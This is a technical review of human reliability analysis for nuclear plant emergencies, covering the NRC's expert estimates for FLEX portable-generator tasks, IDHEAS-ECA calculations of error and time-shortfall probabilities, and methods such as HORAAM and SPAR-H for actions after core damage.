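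The calm-day estimates for moving and connecting equipment assume that one diesel is still running, so they do not apply to a blackout. With both diesels lost, the estimate for transporting the generator would rise from 0.057 to between 0.11 and 0.29. An analyst who used the original value for a blackout in good weather could underestimate the error probability by a factor of about two to five.

### How much the experts disagreed

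According to Xing and colleagues, estimates for the same action differed by up to a factor of ten. The individual answers show larger differences for some tasks. These are the six experts' central estimates for three generator tasks:

| Expert | Decide to use it, no hazard | Transport it, flood | Connect it, no hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
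| D | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| E | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| F | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.052 | 0.14 | 0.088 |

The experts largely agreed about transport in a flood, but for the decision to use the generator, the highest estimate was 170 times the lowest. Expert E started from SPAR-H's base rate for diagnosis and lowered it because a working diesel gave the crew more time, while Expert B imagined a hurried setup.

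Many of the estimates differed because the experts imagined different plants. For connecting the generator, Expert A pictured colour-coded plugs and a task as simple as those in the emergency procedures. Expert C pictured an unfamiliar machine, many breakers to open first, and instructions that staff seldom read and had never physically tested. For the flood, Expert A still gave a failure probability of 0.01, assuming the generator was indoors, while Expert C gave 0.3 and described wind, rain and doors that someone had to prop open. The published average of 0.16 may not describe either plant well.

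Averaging also gives high estimates more influence. Experts C and D account for three quarters of the calm-day average for connecting the generator. A geometric mean, which reduces the influence of high estimates, gives 0.048 instead of 0.088. The project team chose the ordinary average partly because nobody had been able to check the experts' judgments against known error rates.

### The missing distributions

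The NRC report's most serious criticism is of its own method. The experts gave a central value and two limits for each probability, but they felt they knew too little about FLEX to say how likely the values in between were. Xing and colleagues call this omission a "fundamental flaw" because a risk model needs the whole distribution.

As a result, nobody can calculate the average of an expert's distribution, which risk models normally use. The project team used the central estimates instead, after the experts said they made no distinction between the two. The difference can matter when a distribution has a long upper tail, and its size depends on the curve an analyst fits to the estimates. For example, the calm-day estimate for transporting the generator has a 50th percentile of 0.057 and a 99th of 0.27. A lognormal curve fitted to those values, a common choice for such probabilities, has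 an average of 0.071, a quarter higher than the value in the table.

The published ranges are also too narrow to represent the whole panel, because the team averaged the experts' limits. It did not have the distributions it would have needed to combine their views properly. For the decision to use the generator, the published 99th percentile is 0.10, the average of the six upper limits. This implies a chance of less than one in a hundred that the true probability is above 0.17. But Expert B thought there was an even chance of that, and B has one sixth of the weight, so the panel as a whole gave it at least a one-in-twelve chance.

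The project team cut other steps too. It could not recruit people for a pilot, so problems with the schedule and scenarios emerged only at the workshop, where the experts were still settling basic details such as whether the equipment stood indoors. NRC guidance recommends a separate workshop on the data, but the team held a two-hour teleconference instead, and the organisers did not make the experts state which data they had used. Two peer reviewers commented throughout but never wrote a final assessment.

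### Using the numbers

Two of the project's leaders, Xing and Kichline, reviewed a summary of the results and other papers from their own project, and concluded that they contained useful material for the agency's licensing reviews, according to an NRC memo. The report limits the estimates' use as benchmarks to the scenarios and actions the panel defined. The estimates describe FLEX as it stood in 2018, before the improvements that a later NRC team took into account in estimates for specific plants.

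The benchmarks are six experts' opinions, so they cannot validate a new method the way observed error rates could. The NRC also used those opinions in developing IDHEAS-ECA, so similar values from that method would not be independent confirmation.

For an analyst at another plant, the experts' reasons are more useful than their average probabilities because they involve facts the analyst can check, such as whether connection points are indoors, whether breakers are labeled, and who decides when to stop waiting for the diesel. But the reasons have limits. One expert wanted to drop unfamiliarity as a factor because nobody can quantify the effect of something unforeseen.

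A reviewer could use the results to question a very low error probability. For example, a plant's claim of 0.001 for connecting a generator in a flood would be far below the panel's best case of 0.043. The claim might still be reasonable if the generator were already in position, since Expert F recommended 0.001 for equipment set up in advance. The plant would then have to show that the generator was in place and protected from the flood.

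## How does IDHEAS-ECA calculate an error probability, and what did it give for FLEX?

The NRC's expert panel estimated error probabilities for a dozen tasks at one hypothetical plant. The NRC developed IDHEAS-ECA so that staff reviewing claims from other plants could calculate probabilities for those plants. The analyst describes the action, selects the conditions that make it harder from a published list, and combines the numbers assigned to those conditions.

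In 2006, the NRC's commissioners asked for either a single human reliability model for the agency or guidance on when to use each model. In response, staff wrote a general methodology, IDHEAS-G, and then condensed it into a version that analysts could use for routine reviews, including reviews of work outside the control room under severe conditions. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) describes this shorter method and replaces an earlier version with the same title by Xing, Chang and DeJesus (2020).

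### From a scenario to failure modes

The analyst begins with a narrative and a timeline, which cover the state of the plant, any equipment out of service, where people are, what goes wrong, and which signals the crew receives. The analyst then defines the human failure event by stating what counts as success, which signal starts the action, and when it ends. The next step is to identify the critical tasks, which the crew must complete for the action to succeed.

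A critical task can fail in five ways. The examples in the table are illustrative, and the last column gives the lowest probability the NRC assigns to each failure mode.

| Failure mode | FLEX example | Lowest base value |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Nobody notices that the battery voltage is falling | 0.0001 |
| Understanding | The crew wrongly believes a diesel generator is nearly fixed | 0.001 |
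| Decision-making | The crew understands the situation but puts off declaring an ELAP | 0.001 |
| Execution | The field team connects a cable to the wrong terminal | 0.0001 |
| Interteam coordination | The control room closes a breaker before the field team is ready | 0.001 |

The nature of the task determines which failure modes apply. If the crew has to find a reading before it can act, failure of detection applies even in perfect conditions. Each mode after detection assumes that the earlier stages went well, so a crew that misreads a gauge and then decides sensibly based on the wrong reading has failed at detection only. The boundaries are not always obvious. For example, looking for extra readings to resolve a contradiction counts as understanding.

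Interteam coordination covers only work between separate teams, such as the control room and the people at the generator. Misunderstandings within one team fall under the other four modes. The NRC notes that existing methods do not explicitly model coordination between teams, although many of the delays at Fukushima arose in such coordination.

The lowest values apply when nothing about the scenario, the information or the task makes failure more likely. They represent a team whose members check one another's work. A task that involves all five modes therefore has a minimum error probability of

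1 − (0.9999² × 0.999³) = 0.0032.

### How the conditions change the probability

IDHEAS-ECA has 20 performance-influencing factors. Five concern the surroundings, three the plant's systems and equipment, five the people and their organisation, and seven the task. Each factor has a list of attributes, which are specific problems such as "procedure lacks details". The analyst selects the attributes that apply and looks up their values for each failure mode. Every attribute makes failure more likely, so a good condition can lower the error probability only by removing one of these problems.

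Three of the factors set the starting probability: how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. Each has its own probability, and the analyst combines them as if they were independent causes of failure:

base = 1 − (1 − familiarity) × (1 − information) × (1 − complexity)

The attributes of the other 17 factors have weights, written w. A weight of 2 means that the condition, on its own, doubles the probability. For each failure mode,

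probability = base × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / Re,

where Re is a recovery factor for the chance that someone notices and corrects the error. It is 1 unless the analyst can justify a higher value.

The IDHEAS-ECA formula adds the effects of the weights, while SPAR-H multiplies them. In the earlier SPAR-H example, the multipliers raised the base probability by a factor of 600. With the IDHEAS-ECA formula, the same numbers would raise it by a factor of only 18.

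Finally, the analyst combines all the failure modes of all the critical tasks into Pc, the probability of failure through human error, and adds the probability Pt that the crew runs out of time:

Pc = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × …

P = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt)

### Connecting a generator at night

Suppose the control room has ordered a field team to connect and start a portable generator on a cold, wet night after a flood. The analyst treats the job as one critical task with two failure modes, execution and interteam coordination. Coordination is included because the team and the control room must agree when to put the generator into service. The values below are the NRC's, but the ratings are illustrative.

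For execution, the team has trained for the scenario but rarely performs the job (0.001), and the procedure is straightforward but has many steps (0.001). Together, these give a base of 1 − 0.999² = 0.002. The information factor has no value for execution. For coordination, the messages are simple, which gives a base of 0.0015.

| Condition | Weight for execution | Weight for coordination |
|---|---|---|
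| Poor lighting | 2 | – |
| Cold, below 5 °C | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| Strong wind and rain during physical work | 1.5 | – |
| Procedure lacks details | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Training less often than every four years | 10 | 5 |
| Poor communication links between teams | – | 2 |

The calculation is then:

Execution: 0.002 × (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.2 + 9) = 0.002 × 13.2 = 0.0264

Coordination: 0.0015 × (1 + 0.15 + 0.1 + 4 + 1) = 0.0015 × 6.25 = 0.0094

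Pc = 1 − (0.9736 × 0.9906) = 0.036

If the crew has enough time, it fails about once in 28 attempts. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Changed assumption | Pc |
|---|---|
| The team trains at least every six months | 0.012 |
| The procedure is detailed | 0.033 |
| The team has gone without sleep | 0.038 |
| The analyst splits the job into two critical tasks under the same conditions | 0.070 |
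| The cold is extreme and the connections need precise handling | 0.073 |
| The weights multiply instead of adding | 0.21 |
| The scenario is unfamiliar as well as rarely performed | 0.45 |

The familiarity rating has by far the largest effect. The NRC's value for execution is 0.001 for a scenario that crews have trained on but seldom perform, 0.033 for an unfamiliar one, and 0.35 for an extremely rare one. The NRC gives the Fukushima accident as an example of an extremely rare scenario. A FLEX crew that last practised three years ago could reasonably fall into either of the first two categories, and that choice alone changes the result by a factor of 13. With 0.35, the execution formula gives 4.6, which is impossible as a probability. SPAR-H has a correction for this, but the IDHEAS-ECA formula has no upper limit as written.

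Because the weights add, a large one leaves the smaller ones with little effect on the total. Lack of sleep alone doubles the execution error probability. In this example, it raises the total only from 0.036 to 0.038, because infrequent training already contributes so much. Some members of the 2018 panel expected formal training to cut error probabilities about tenfold, but here even training every six months reduces the total only to a third of its value. The NRC acknowledges that some factors interact, so a simple sum may be a poor estimate.

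IDHEAS-ECA also has no published weight for the intervals at which many FLEX crews would train. The weight for execution is 1 for training at least every six months, 1.2 for every six to twelve months, and 10 for less often than every four years. The panel assumed an interval of two to four years. The NRC's software lets the analyst choose a point on a ten-step scale and interpolates between the published values, so the result depends partly on judgment. Another attribute, also with a weight of 10, covers training outside the nuclear industry's formal training system. An analyst who selected both would raise the execution probability by two thirds and might be counting one shortcoming twice.

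Splitting the job nearly doubles the calculated error probability even though the crew does the same work. An analyst may have good reason to separate transport from connection if the conditions differ. If the conditions are the same, the analyst can treat the whole action as one critical task under the NRC's worksheet. Two analysts who divide a job differently will get different probabilities even if they agree about every condition.

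Analysts must rely even more on judgment for recovery. They may credit it only if the crew can return to the failed task, has a signal that something is wrong, has someone responsible for watching for that signal, and has enough time to correct the problem. If so, the analyst chooses a recovery factor, but the NRC gives no reference values because staff had not studied recovery thoroughly enough. Another NRC method has factors from 2 to 20, but experts estimated those for licensed control-room crews following familiar procedures. The data behind the base values and weights already include checking by colleagues, so an analyst who applies a recovery factor for ordinary checks may count them twice.

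### When the crew runs out of time

IDHEAS-ECA treats both the time required and the time available as uncertain, and calculates the chance that the first exceeds the second. In general form,

Pt = ∫ [1 − F(t)] g(t) dt,

where F(t) is the probability that the crew finishes by time t and g(t) is the probability density of the time available. The integral considers every possible deadline and weights the chance of missing each one by how likely that deadline is.

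If the two times are independent and follow normal distributions, the integral reduces to

Pt = 1 − Φ[(A − R) / √(sA² + sR²)],

where A and R are the average times available and required, sA and sR are their standard deviations, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose a job takes 120 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and the crew has exactly 180 minutes. The deadline is two standard deviations above the average, so

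Pt = 1 − Φ(60 / 30) = 0.02.

In practice, nobody knows exactly how long the batteries will last. If the time available also has a standard deviation of 40 minutes,

Pt = 1 − Φ(60 / √(30² + 40²)) = 1 − Φ(1.2) = 0.12.

The averages are unchanged, but the crew is now about five times as likely to finish too late. With the generator example's Pc of 0.036, the total error probability is 0.057 if the deadline is certain and 0.15 if it is uncertain. In the second case, the crew is more likely to run out of time than to make a mistake.

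Pt also depends on the shape of the distributions of time required and time available. The NRC calculates it for a job with a median duration of 20 minutes and a 95 per cent chance of completion within 24. The median time available is 30 minutes, with a 95 per cent chance that it is no more than 35. The time required follows a lognormal distribution, whose long tail represents slow crews.

| Distribution of the time available | Pt |
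|---|---|
| Fixed at 30 minutes | 0.00013 |
| Lognormal | 0.0029 |
| Gamma | 0.0029 |
| Normal | 0.0059 |
| Weibull | 0.025 |

The highest result is almost 200 times the lowest. The four distributions that allow for uncertainty have the same median and 95th percentile and differ mainly in how likely they make an unusually short deadline. The NRC had too little information to recommend any of them, but it suggests starting with the lognormal and testing the others.

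To estimate the time required, the NRC relies on work by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which helped it check IDHEAS-DATA, the database behind the method. The laboratory's staff fitted four types of distribution to the times that control-room crews needed in EPRI's simulator experiments, and the lognormal fitted best. As a shortcut, they proposed that an analyst with only one estimate treat it as the median and assume that 95 per cent of crews finish within 1.585 times that time.

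For a median time of 120 minutes and a fixed deadline of 180, the shortcut gives a failure probability of 0.074. But its spread in times comes from work inside the control room, and the NRC warns that this may be too optimistic for work outside it, where times can vary more. If the spread on the logarithmic scale is twice as large for that work, the probability rises to 0.23.

Analysts also have to separate running late from making mistakes in a rush. Pt assumes that people work at a normal pace, while mistakes they make because they feel rushed belong in Pc, where time pressure has a weight of 3 for execution. Analysts must count the time required until the plant reaches the necessary condition. For a portable pump, that could mean until enough water has entered the reactor, which may be long after someone starts the engine.

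The time available also depends on what the crew did earlier, such as how promptly it declared an ELAP, and the NRC tells analysts to allow for this when they estimate the distribution.

### The 2019 trial

Cooper and Franklin (2020), in *Applying HRA to FLEX – Using IDHEAS-ECA*, describe how NRC and industry analysts tried an early version of the method. Their report is the companion volume to the one on the expert panel. The project team had more plant information than the panel did. Team members and many of the analysts visited one site with a boiling water reactor and another with a pressurised water reactor. FLEX and operations specialists joined the visits and helped write three scenarios:

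- an earthquake that requires the full FLEX strategy
- a complete loss of feedwater on a calm day, in which the crew brings out a FLEX pump
- a station blackout on a calm day, while one of the plant's diesel generators is out of service for long maintenance and a portable generator is already in position.

Three analysts came from the NRC, and three worked for plant owners or a consultancy. They helped finalise the scenarios by telephone, trained remotely in the method, and met at NRC headquarters to calculate the error probabilities.

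Most of the analysts' probabilities for the same action agreed within a factor of ten, with a few outliers. The analysts found the results credible and consistent with their own assessment of each action. Analysts who agree within a factor of ten can still reach different risk estimates. In the invented blackout example, which includes generator breakdowns, raising the error probability from 0.03 to 0.3 increases the core damage frequency by about a factor of four, from 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ per year.

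The trial was also an easy test of agreement. Everyone worked from the same scenarios and definitions, could ask the same specialists, and had reached a common understanding before calculating anything. Earlier comparisons of HRA methods had shown that differences in how analysts describe a situation are an important source of disagreement. Analysts working separately at different plants would probably differ more.

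The NRC's 2022 report makes a similar criticism. The analysts did not have to complete the worksheets, so they started with the software and skipped the analysis of the scenario and tasks and the final check on uncertainty. According to the NRC, the exercise therefore did not verify or validate the method. It confirmed that people could use the tables and software to calculate an error probability, and it provided feedback on the software. Even complete agreement among the analysts would not have shown that the probabilities were correct, because nobody had observed failure rates for these actions.

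Drawing on the site visits, Cooper and Franklin warn against using plants' FLEX timings directly in a risk model. Plants had timed these actions to show regulators that the strategies would work. Some of the times cover work for several reactors at one site, although most risk models represent one reactor. The times may also be too cautious or based on a different measure of success. A plant can validate a FLEX action against its own planned schedule, but in a risk model, success means finishing before the core is damaged, which may allow much less time.

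In some cases, nobody had calculated how much time the crew would have. For example, if a feedwater pump runs for an hour and then fails, the reactor is by then producing less heat than at the start, so the crew has longer to act. Without an analysis of how much longer, neither the median nor the spread of the time available has a sound basis, and calculating Pt exactly adds little.

### How the results compare with the panel's

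The panel's figures correspond to Pc, since they exclude failures caused by running out of time. The trial's scenarios differed too much from the panel's to compare most actions directly. The panel considered a flood, while the trial used an earthquake. In the trial's blackout scenario, the portable generator was already in position, but the panel's crews had to fetch theirs. Applying the NRC's published values to the panel's tasks gives a closer comparison.

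On a calm day, deciding to use the generator is a simple choice in a scenario that crews train for but rarely face, so the base error probability is 0.01. If the procedure does not match the situation, a weight of 17 raises the probability to 0.17. Such a mismatch could easily occur at a plant whose FLEX instructions describe only extreme external events.

Declaring an ELAP involves competing goals, with a base of 0.14. The NRC's description of this attribute includes reluctance when there is a workable alternative. Suppose the crew has trained for the decision but rarely makes it, which adds 0.01. If a small part of the key information is missing, as it might be in a flood, the base for incomplete information is 0.05:

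1 − (0.86 × 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.19

On a calm day, the crew may have no idea when the diesel will be ready. If the key information is largely incomplete, the base error probability is 0.2 and the resulting error probability is 0.32.

For deep load shed, one person works through breakers by flashlight, and the breaker labels do not stand out. The scenario and the many steps again give a base of 0.002, and the weights are 2 for the light and 3.38 for the labels. Nobody is available to check the work, and the NRC's tables list this under two attributes. The staffing attribute, lack of a peer check, has a weight of 1.1. The work process attribute, lack of peer checking or supervision, has a weight of 10 for execution. The total error probability is 0.009 with the staffing attribute and 0.027 with the work process attribute.

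| Action | Panel's central estimate | IDHEAS-ECA with these ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to use the generator, no hazard | 0.052 | 0.01 to 0.17 |
| Connect and start the generator, flood | 0.16 | 0.036 to 0.45 |
| Deep load shed, flood | 0.080 | 0.009 to 0.027 |
| Declare ELAP, flood | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Declare ELAP, no hazard | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The close agreement on declaring an ELAP is not evidence that either figure is right, because the tables allow so many plausible combinations that someone who knows the panel's answer can usually find one that reproduces it. The load-shed results are more informative because both are well below the panel's estimate. They are also below the 0.036 derived from German maintenance records for 18 breakers. The results may be low partly because the method uses the same base value for any procedure with many steps, whether the crew has to open 18 breakers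 or more than 70.

An IDHEAS-ECA result could be lower than the panel's estimate for the same kind of action for several reasons, which have different implications for a plant.

Better plant information can change the result a great deal without making the plant any safer, as the familiarity rating showed. An analyst who has seen the generator and its connections does not have to assume the worst case. The visits also showed that plants across the industry use common connections, so off-site equipment should be easier to connect than an analyst might assume.

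More frequent training would make crews more reliable. In the worked example, it cuts Pc from 0.036 to 0.012. A plant should be able to support this claim with its training records.

**Clearer procedures** improve decisions more than manual work. A matching procedure reduces the probability of a wrong decision about the generator from 0.17 to 0.01, but adding detail to the connection procedure only lowers Pc from 0.036 to 0.033. Cooper and Franklin concluded that plants should receive credit for using FLEX equipment in ordinary emergencies only if the emergency operating procedures tell crews clearly when to deploy it and crews have enough time.

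If the weights in the generator example were multiplied, Pc would be 0.21 instead of 0.036. A plant that switched from a method that multiplies weights to IDHEAS-ECA could therefore report a much lower error probability with no change in the plant or crew.

The 2019 trial cannot separate these causes because the plant information, scenarios and method all changed at once. Analysts would have to apply the old and new methods to the same plant with the same information to isolate the effect of the method. Measuring the effect of training or procedures would require applying one method to the plant before and after the change.

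### Which values rest on data

Cooper and Franklin describe IDHEAS as the first NRC method since THERP with its own database. IDHEAS-DATA contains error rates from sources such as nuclear operations, simulator exercises and psychological experiments, sorted by failure mode and condition. For the 2022 report, NRC staff used the data available by July 2019. They gave the most weight to data that nuclear plants had collected systematically for HRA, and the least to laboratory experiments with students.

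If several measurements applied to one value, staff started with the most relevant and used the others to adjust for its uncertainties. If a source measured several conditions together, staff fitted values to the data or, when there were only a few measurements, took the middle of the plausible range. They then compared the results with published rankings of common errors and conditions. The appendix presents most of the values as based on error data, but according to another chapter, staff also used interpolation, reasoning and engineering judgment because they had so little data.

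| Part of the calculation | Basis |
|---|---|
| Most base probabilities and weights | Error data, supplemented by interpolation and judgment |
| Weights of 1.1 used as placeholders | Evidence that the condition causes problems, but no numbers |
| Weights of 1.2 used as placeholders | Measurements of performance that staff could not convert into error rates |
| Weights of 10 to 50 for poor work prioritisation and scheduling | Three experts, in 2021 |
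| Recovery factor | The analyst's judgment |
| Spread in the time required | Simulator data from control rooms, if the analyst uses the shortcut |

The placeholders affect FLEX in particular. All six staffing attributes, including missing key staff and people without the necessary skills, have a weight of 1.1 for every failure mode. At that weight, losing key people would raise the error probability by only 10 per cent. The NRC does not claim to have measured this effect and states that the real one could be larger or smaller. An analyst can represent some of the problem elsewhere, for instance by allowing more time for the work or selecting "inadequate team", which has a weight of 2. But an analyst who uses only the staffing factor for a site cut off by a flood will almost certainly underestimate the problem.

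The tables also have no data for some tool problems, such as equipment that does not work properly because of age or lack of power. This problem also has a weight of 1.1, while using a crane or hoist to load or unload equipment has a weight of 10. THERP had no rates for loading, towing or unloading. The new tables fill part of that gap, but they have no separate base rate for towing a generator.

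The highest weight in the tables is 50, which applies to understanding and decision-making when people prioritise and schedule work badly. Multiplying the lowest base value, 0.001, by this weight gives an error probability of 0.05. The weight comes from the three experts consulted in 2021, and the NRC requires analysts who use it to document its uncertainty. Three experts' opinions are a weak basis for the highest weight, although bad prioritisation was a problem at Fukushima.

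The base values and weights are single numbers without ranges, so IDHEAS-ECA does not yet provide full distributions, which the panel's estimates also lacked. The analyst can vary the ratings to see how much the result changes, but this does not show how uncertain the values themselves are. The NRC proposes to replace these single numbers with distributions and update them as data arrive, as it already does for equipment failure rates. A placeholder weight of 1.1 would then become a wide range, showing how little is known about the effect.

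Pacific Northwest's work on completion times supports the shape of one distribution for indoor work, but it does not test the weights for training, darkness or missing staff. In 2022 the NRC was still preparing a separate report on how it verified the error data, including its evaluation of the original sources.

### How the NRC uses the method

By the end of 2020, the NRC had added FLEX strategies to its risk models for all operating US reactors, so it needed error probabilities for them. In 2021, six analysts applied IDHEAS-ECA and new guidance on dependency between human failures to six examples. The guidance is necessary because the calculation described here covers one human failure event at a time. If an accident includes both a late ELAP declaration and a generator failure, the analyst has to assess separately how the first affects the second.

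In October 2022 the NRC declared IDHEAS-ECA acceptable for risk-informed decisions, provided that the risk model is meant to be consistent with NRC guidance on model quality. The NRC expected its staff to use the method in the same reviews and evaluations in which they use the agency's risk models, including those in which plants seek credit for portable equipment. Analysts who use the method still have to justify their ratings.

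A reviewer can therefore learn more from the list of ratings than from the final probability. If a plant cites frequent training to support an error probability of 0.012 for connecting its generator, the reviewer can ask for the training records. If the claim depends on treating a flood at night as a familiar scenario, the plant should show that its crews have practised the job in similar conditions. The reviewer can also change that rating to "unfamiliar" and see whether the plant's case still holds.

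## How are actions after core damage analysed?

IDHEAS-ECA requires the analyst to define success before calculating anything. This is usually straightforward while the core is intact, because the crew succeeds if it keeps the core cool. Once the core has started to melt, the people in charge may have to choose between actions that could each do harm, and their written guidance leaves the choice to them.

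A Level 1 risk assessment estimates how often accidents damage the core. A Level 2 assessment estimates how much radioactive material then escapes from the plant, and a Level 3 assessment covers the effects on health and the environment. Venting a containment after the core has melted is a Level 2 action, but most HRA methods come from Level 1 work.

### Options instead of steps

*SAMG-based human reliability analysis method in support of Level 2 PSA* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes the severe accident management guidelines (SAMGs) of a Korean plant. (PSA is another name for PRA.) The guidelines apply once the core exit temperature passes 650 °C. When the technical support center is ready, it takes command from the control room. Its staff compare a few readings, such as containment pressure and hydrogen, with set limits. If a reading is outside its limit, they turn to the guideline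 for a particular strategy, such as injecting water into the steam generators.

The staff then check which equipment still works, weigh the strategy's benefits against its possible harm, and decide whether to use it. If they go ahead, they choose a route for the water, instruct the control room, check the result and watch for later side effects. The control room directs field teams with portable equipment. If hydrogen, containment pressure or the release of radioactivity passes a higher limit, the staff suspend everything else to deal with it.

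The difference from emergency operating procedures is one of degree, since those procedures leave some room for judgment and a few severe accident measures have clear criteria. But nobody can fully work out the best response in advance, because nobody knows how the melting core will behave. Some of that uncertainty remains during the accident, when instruments may have failed or may give misleading readings.

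All this makes "failure" hard to define. Suppose the center decides not to inject water into the steam generators. At the Korean plant, injecting water can release radioactive material, and the center has to consult an off-site emergency facility first. Park, Jeon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Remaining and emerging issues pertaining to the human reliability analysis* that doing nothing can be a serious option under such guidelines. Existing methods assume that the crew should carry out the prescribed task, so the decision would count as an error under them.

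An analyst can avoid judging the decision by asking only whether water reaches the steam generators. With invented figures, suppose the center decides to inject in 70 per cent of such situations and the teams then fail one time in ten:

P(no injection) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

Most of this probability comes from decisions that may have been right. More practice with the pump could reduce it by at most 0.07. The risk model must also include the harm the injection might do, or every decision to wait will look like a mistake.

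### HORAAM, a method from crisis exercises

France's nuclear safety institute, IRSN, prepared its first Level 2 assessment of the country's 900-megawatt reactors around 2000. Simulator results for crews following emergency procedures were little help because they did not cover information exchange and decisions in the crisis centers. IRSN therefore collected data by observing France's regular crisis exercises at its own crisis center, at the headquarters of the operator EDF and at several plants. Fauchille, Bonneville and Maguer (2014), in *Experience feedback from Fukushima towards Human Reliability Analysis*, describe the resulting method, HORAAM (Human and Organizational Reliability Analysis in Accident Management).

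The developers chose seven influence factors based on what they saw in the exercises, then interviewed crisis experts to check the list and rank the factors. The last column of the table shows what IRSN concluded after comparing the method with the Fukushima accident.

| Factor, most influential first | Ratings | Verdict after Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| Time for decision | Short, medium, long | Keep, but "short" means more hours in a damaged plant |
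| Information and measurements | Satisfactory, unsatisfactory | Keep |
| Difficulty of the decision | Easy, medium, difficult | Keep |
| Difficulty for the operator | Easy, difficult | Keep |
| Conditions on site, such as radiation, heat or smoke | Normal, difficult | Give more weight |
| Difficulty of the scenario | Easy, difficult | Remove, because other factors cover it |
| Involvement of the crisis organisation | None, local, local and national | Rate its availability for each reactor |

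The analyst rates the factors in order, and each rating selects a branch of a decision tree. The final branch gives the probability of failure. The ratings allow 432 combinations, but the tree has only about a hundred branches, which is still far too many to cover with exercise results.

The developers therefore relied on the experts. They looked for combinations of three factors on which most experts agreed, rather than asking for a score for each factor and converting the scores into probabilities, because the factors depend on one another. Good instruments, for example, make a decision both faster and easier. The developers assigned a branch a failure probability of 0.0001 if the experts considered success certain, and 1 if they considered failure certain. They filled in the branches between these extremes using favourable and unfavourable pairs of factors, together with the experts' scores.

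The exercises supplied the factors, but the probabilities are expert opinion. The lowest value, 0.0001, is especially hard to defend. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure probability is below 0.0001 would take about 30,000 successes in a row. The value is also about a thirtieth of the minimum that IDHEAS-ECA gives a task involving all five of its failure modes.

### What the comparison with Fukushima showed

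IRSN based its 2012 comparison mainly on the interim report of the Japanese government's investigation. The comparison covered the first few days of the accident. IRSN assumed that injecting water and lowering reactor pressure pose similar problems in French reactors, although the designs differ.

Fauchille and colleagues concluded that the first four factors were well chosen. Time was the most instructive factor. Unit 1 had a few hours before core damage, Unit 3 about 40 and Unit 2 about 70. Even with the longer times, the crews ran out of time because simple jobs took so long. IRSN suggests that "short" should mean about ten hours in a badly damaged plant, compared with about one hour in normal surroundings. An analyst who rates six hours as "medium" because it is much longer than an hour would therefore choose too favourable a branch.

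The loss of information also affected people outside the control room. Normally a display system shows the same plant data to the control room, the site's crisis team and TEPCO's headquarters. Without power, people passed on readings by telephone, slowly and with gaps. The crisis team struggled to decide which reactor to help first because it did not know the state of each one. The superintendent gave priority to restoring instruments, and other work suffered as a result.

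The fourth factor covers skills and procedures. The contractor's staff who normally drove the fire engines stopped work because the radiation exceeded what their contract allowed, and TEPCO's operators were not trained to inject water into a reactor with the engines. A plant with a good procedure and a trained team could still lose that team because of a contract limit, so the analyst needs to know who employs the people and what they have agreed to do.

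IRSN found that HORAAM gave too little weight to conditions on site. IRSN considers high dose rates the main cause of failed actions at Fukushima, yet HORAAM ranks this factor only fifth. HORAAM also assumes that the French crisis organisation is in place four hours after the accident begins and that its influence then stays constant. At a site with several damaged reactors, however, the team may be present but busy with another reactor. IRSN proposed that the crisis-organisation factor rate whether the team is available for the reactor in question, which would depend on how far other jobs had progressed.

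Communication with field workers also has no obvious place in the tree. The information factor covers measurements in the control room and their transmission to the crisis teams. But IRSN lists the field teams' lack of working phones among the main causes of delay at Fukushima.

The comparison supports the choice of factors better than their ranking. Nearly every factor was bad in the three damaged reactors, so the accident cannot show which mattered most. Units 5 and 6, where crews had more power and better information, would have provided some contrast. IRSN also compared only the factors, not the probabilities. Any method that gives a high failure probability when every factor is bad would have passed a comparison of probabilities.

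### Can SPAR-H be used after core damage?

Many plants already have an HRA method and would rather extend it than learn another. Boring and colleagues examined this option for the Canadian regulator in *Applicability of Simplified Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Severe Accidents* (2015) and found drawbacks in each specialised approach. At the Swiss plant Beznau, analysts had used THERP and a related method to produce a single table of probabilities based on task difficulty, which Boring and colleagues consider no better than screening. EDF's method, MERMOS, includes the national crisis teams, but it takes a great deal of work and requires crisis managers' time. Neither MERMOS nor HORAAM deals directly with severe accident guidelines.

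SPAR-H looked more promising because its eight factors are so general. Boring and colleagues draw on a Chinese analysis that matched those factors to the special features of a severe accident.

| Feature of the accident | SPAR-H factors that cover it |
|---|---|
| Extra emergency teams that must communicate and coordinate | Available time, complexity, work processes |
| Severe accident guidelines | Complexity, experience, procedures |
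| Unfamiliar scenario, with heat, smoke or radiation | Available time, stress, experience, ergonomics, fitness for duty, work processes |
| Places that are hard to reach | Available time, or a probability of 1 if nobody can get there |
| Special tools | Available time, complexity, experience, or a probability of 1 if nobody can get the tools |

All eight factors therefore still apply in name. But SPAR-H allows only one rating for each factor, and available time appears in four rows of the table, so the analyst has to combine delays from talking to other teams, crossing contaminated areas and finding tools in a single rating. The table also has no row for an action that may do harm. The analyst could rate the decision to take such an action as complex, but the rating would not show why people hesitated.

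The multipliers are a bigger problem, because nobody has validated them for severe accidents. The multiplier of 50 for missing or misleading indications alone raises the base error probability for diagnosis to 0.5, and high stress doubles it to 1. A severe accident can easily involve both, so the method may produce similar error probabilities for well-prepared and badly prepared plants.

A factor of 50 may not be too high. Raganelli and Kirwan, in *Can we quantify human reliability in Level 2 PSA?* (2014), report that an international comparison of HRA methods found it appropriate. That comparison used licensed crews in a simulator, with misleading instruments but ordinary emergency procedures, so it provides little evidence of how the factor combines with radiation, exhaustion and an unfamiliar team.

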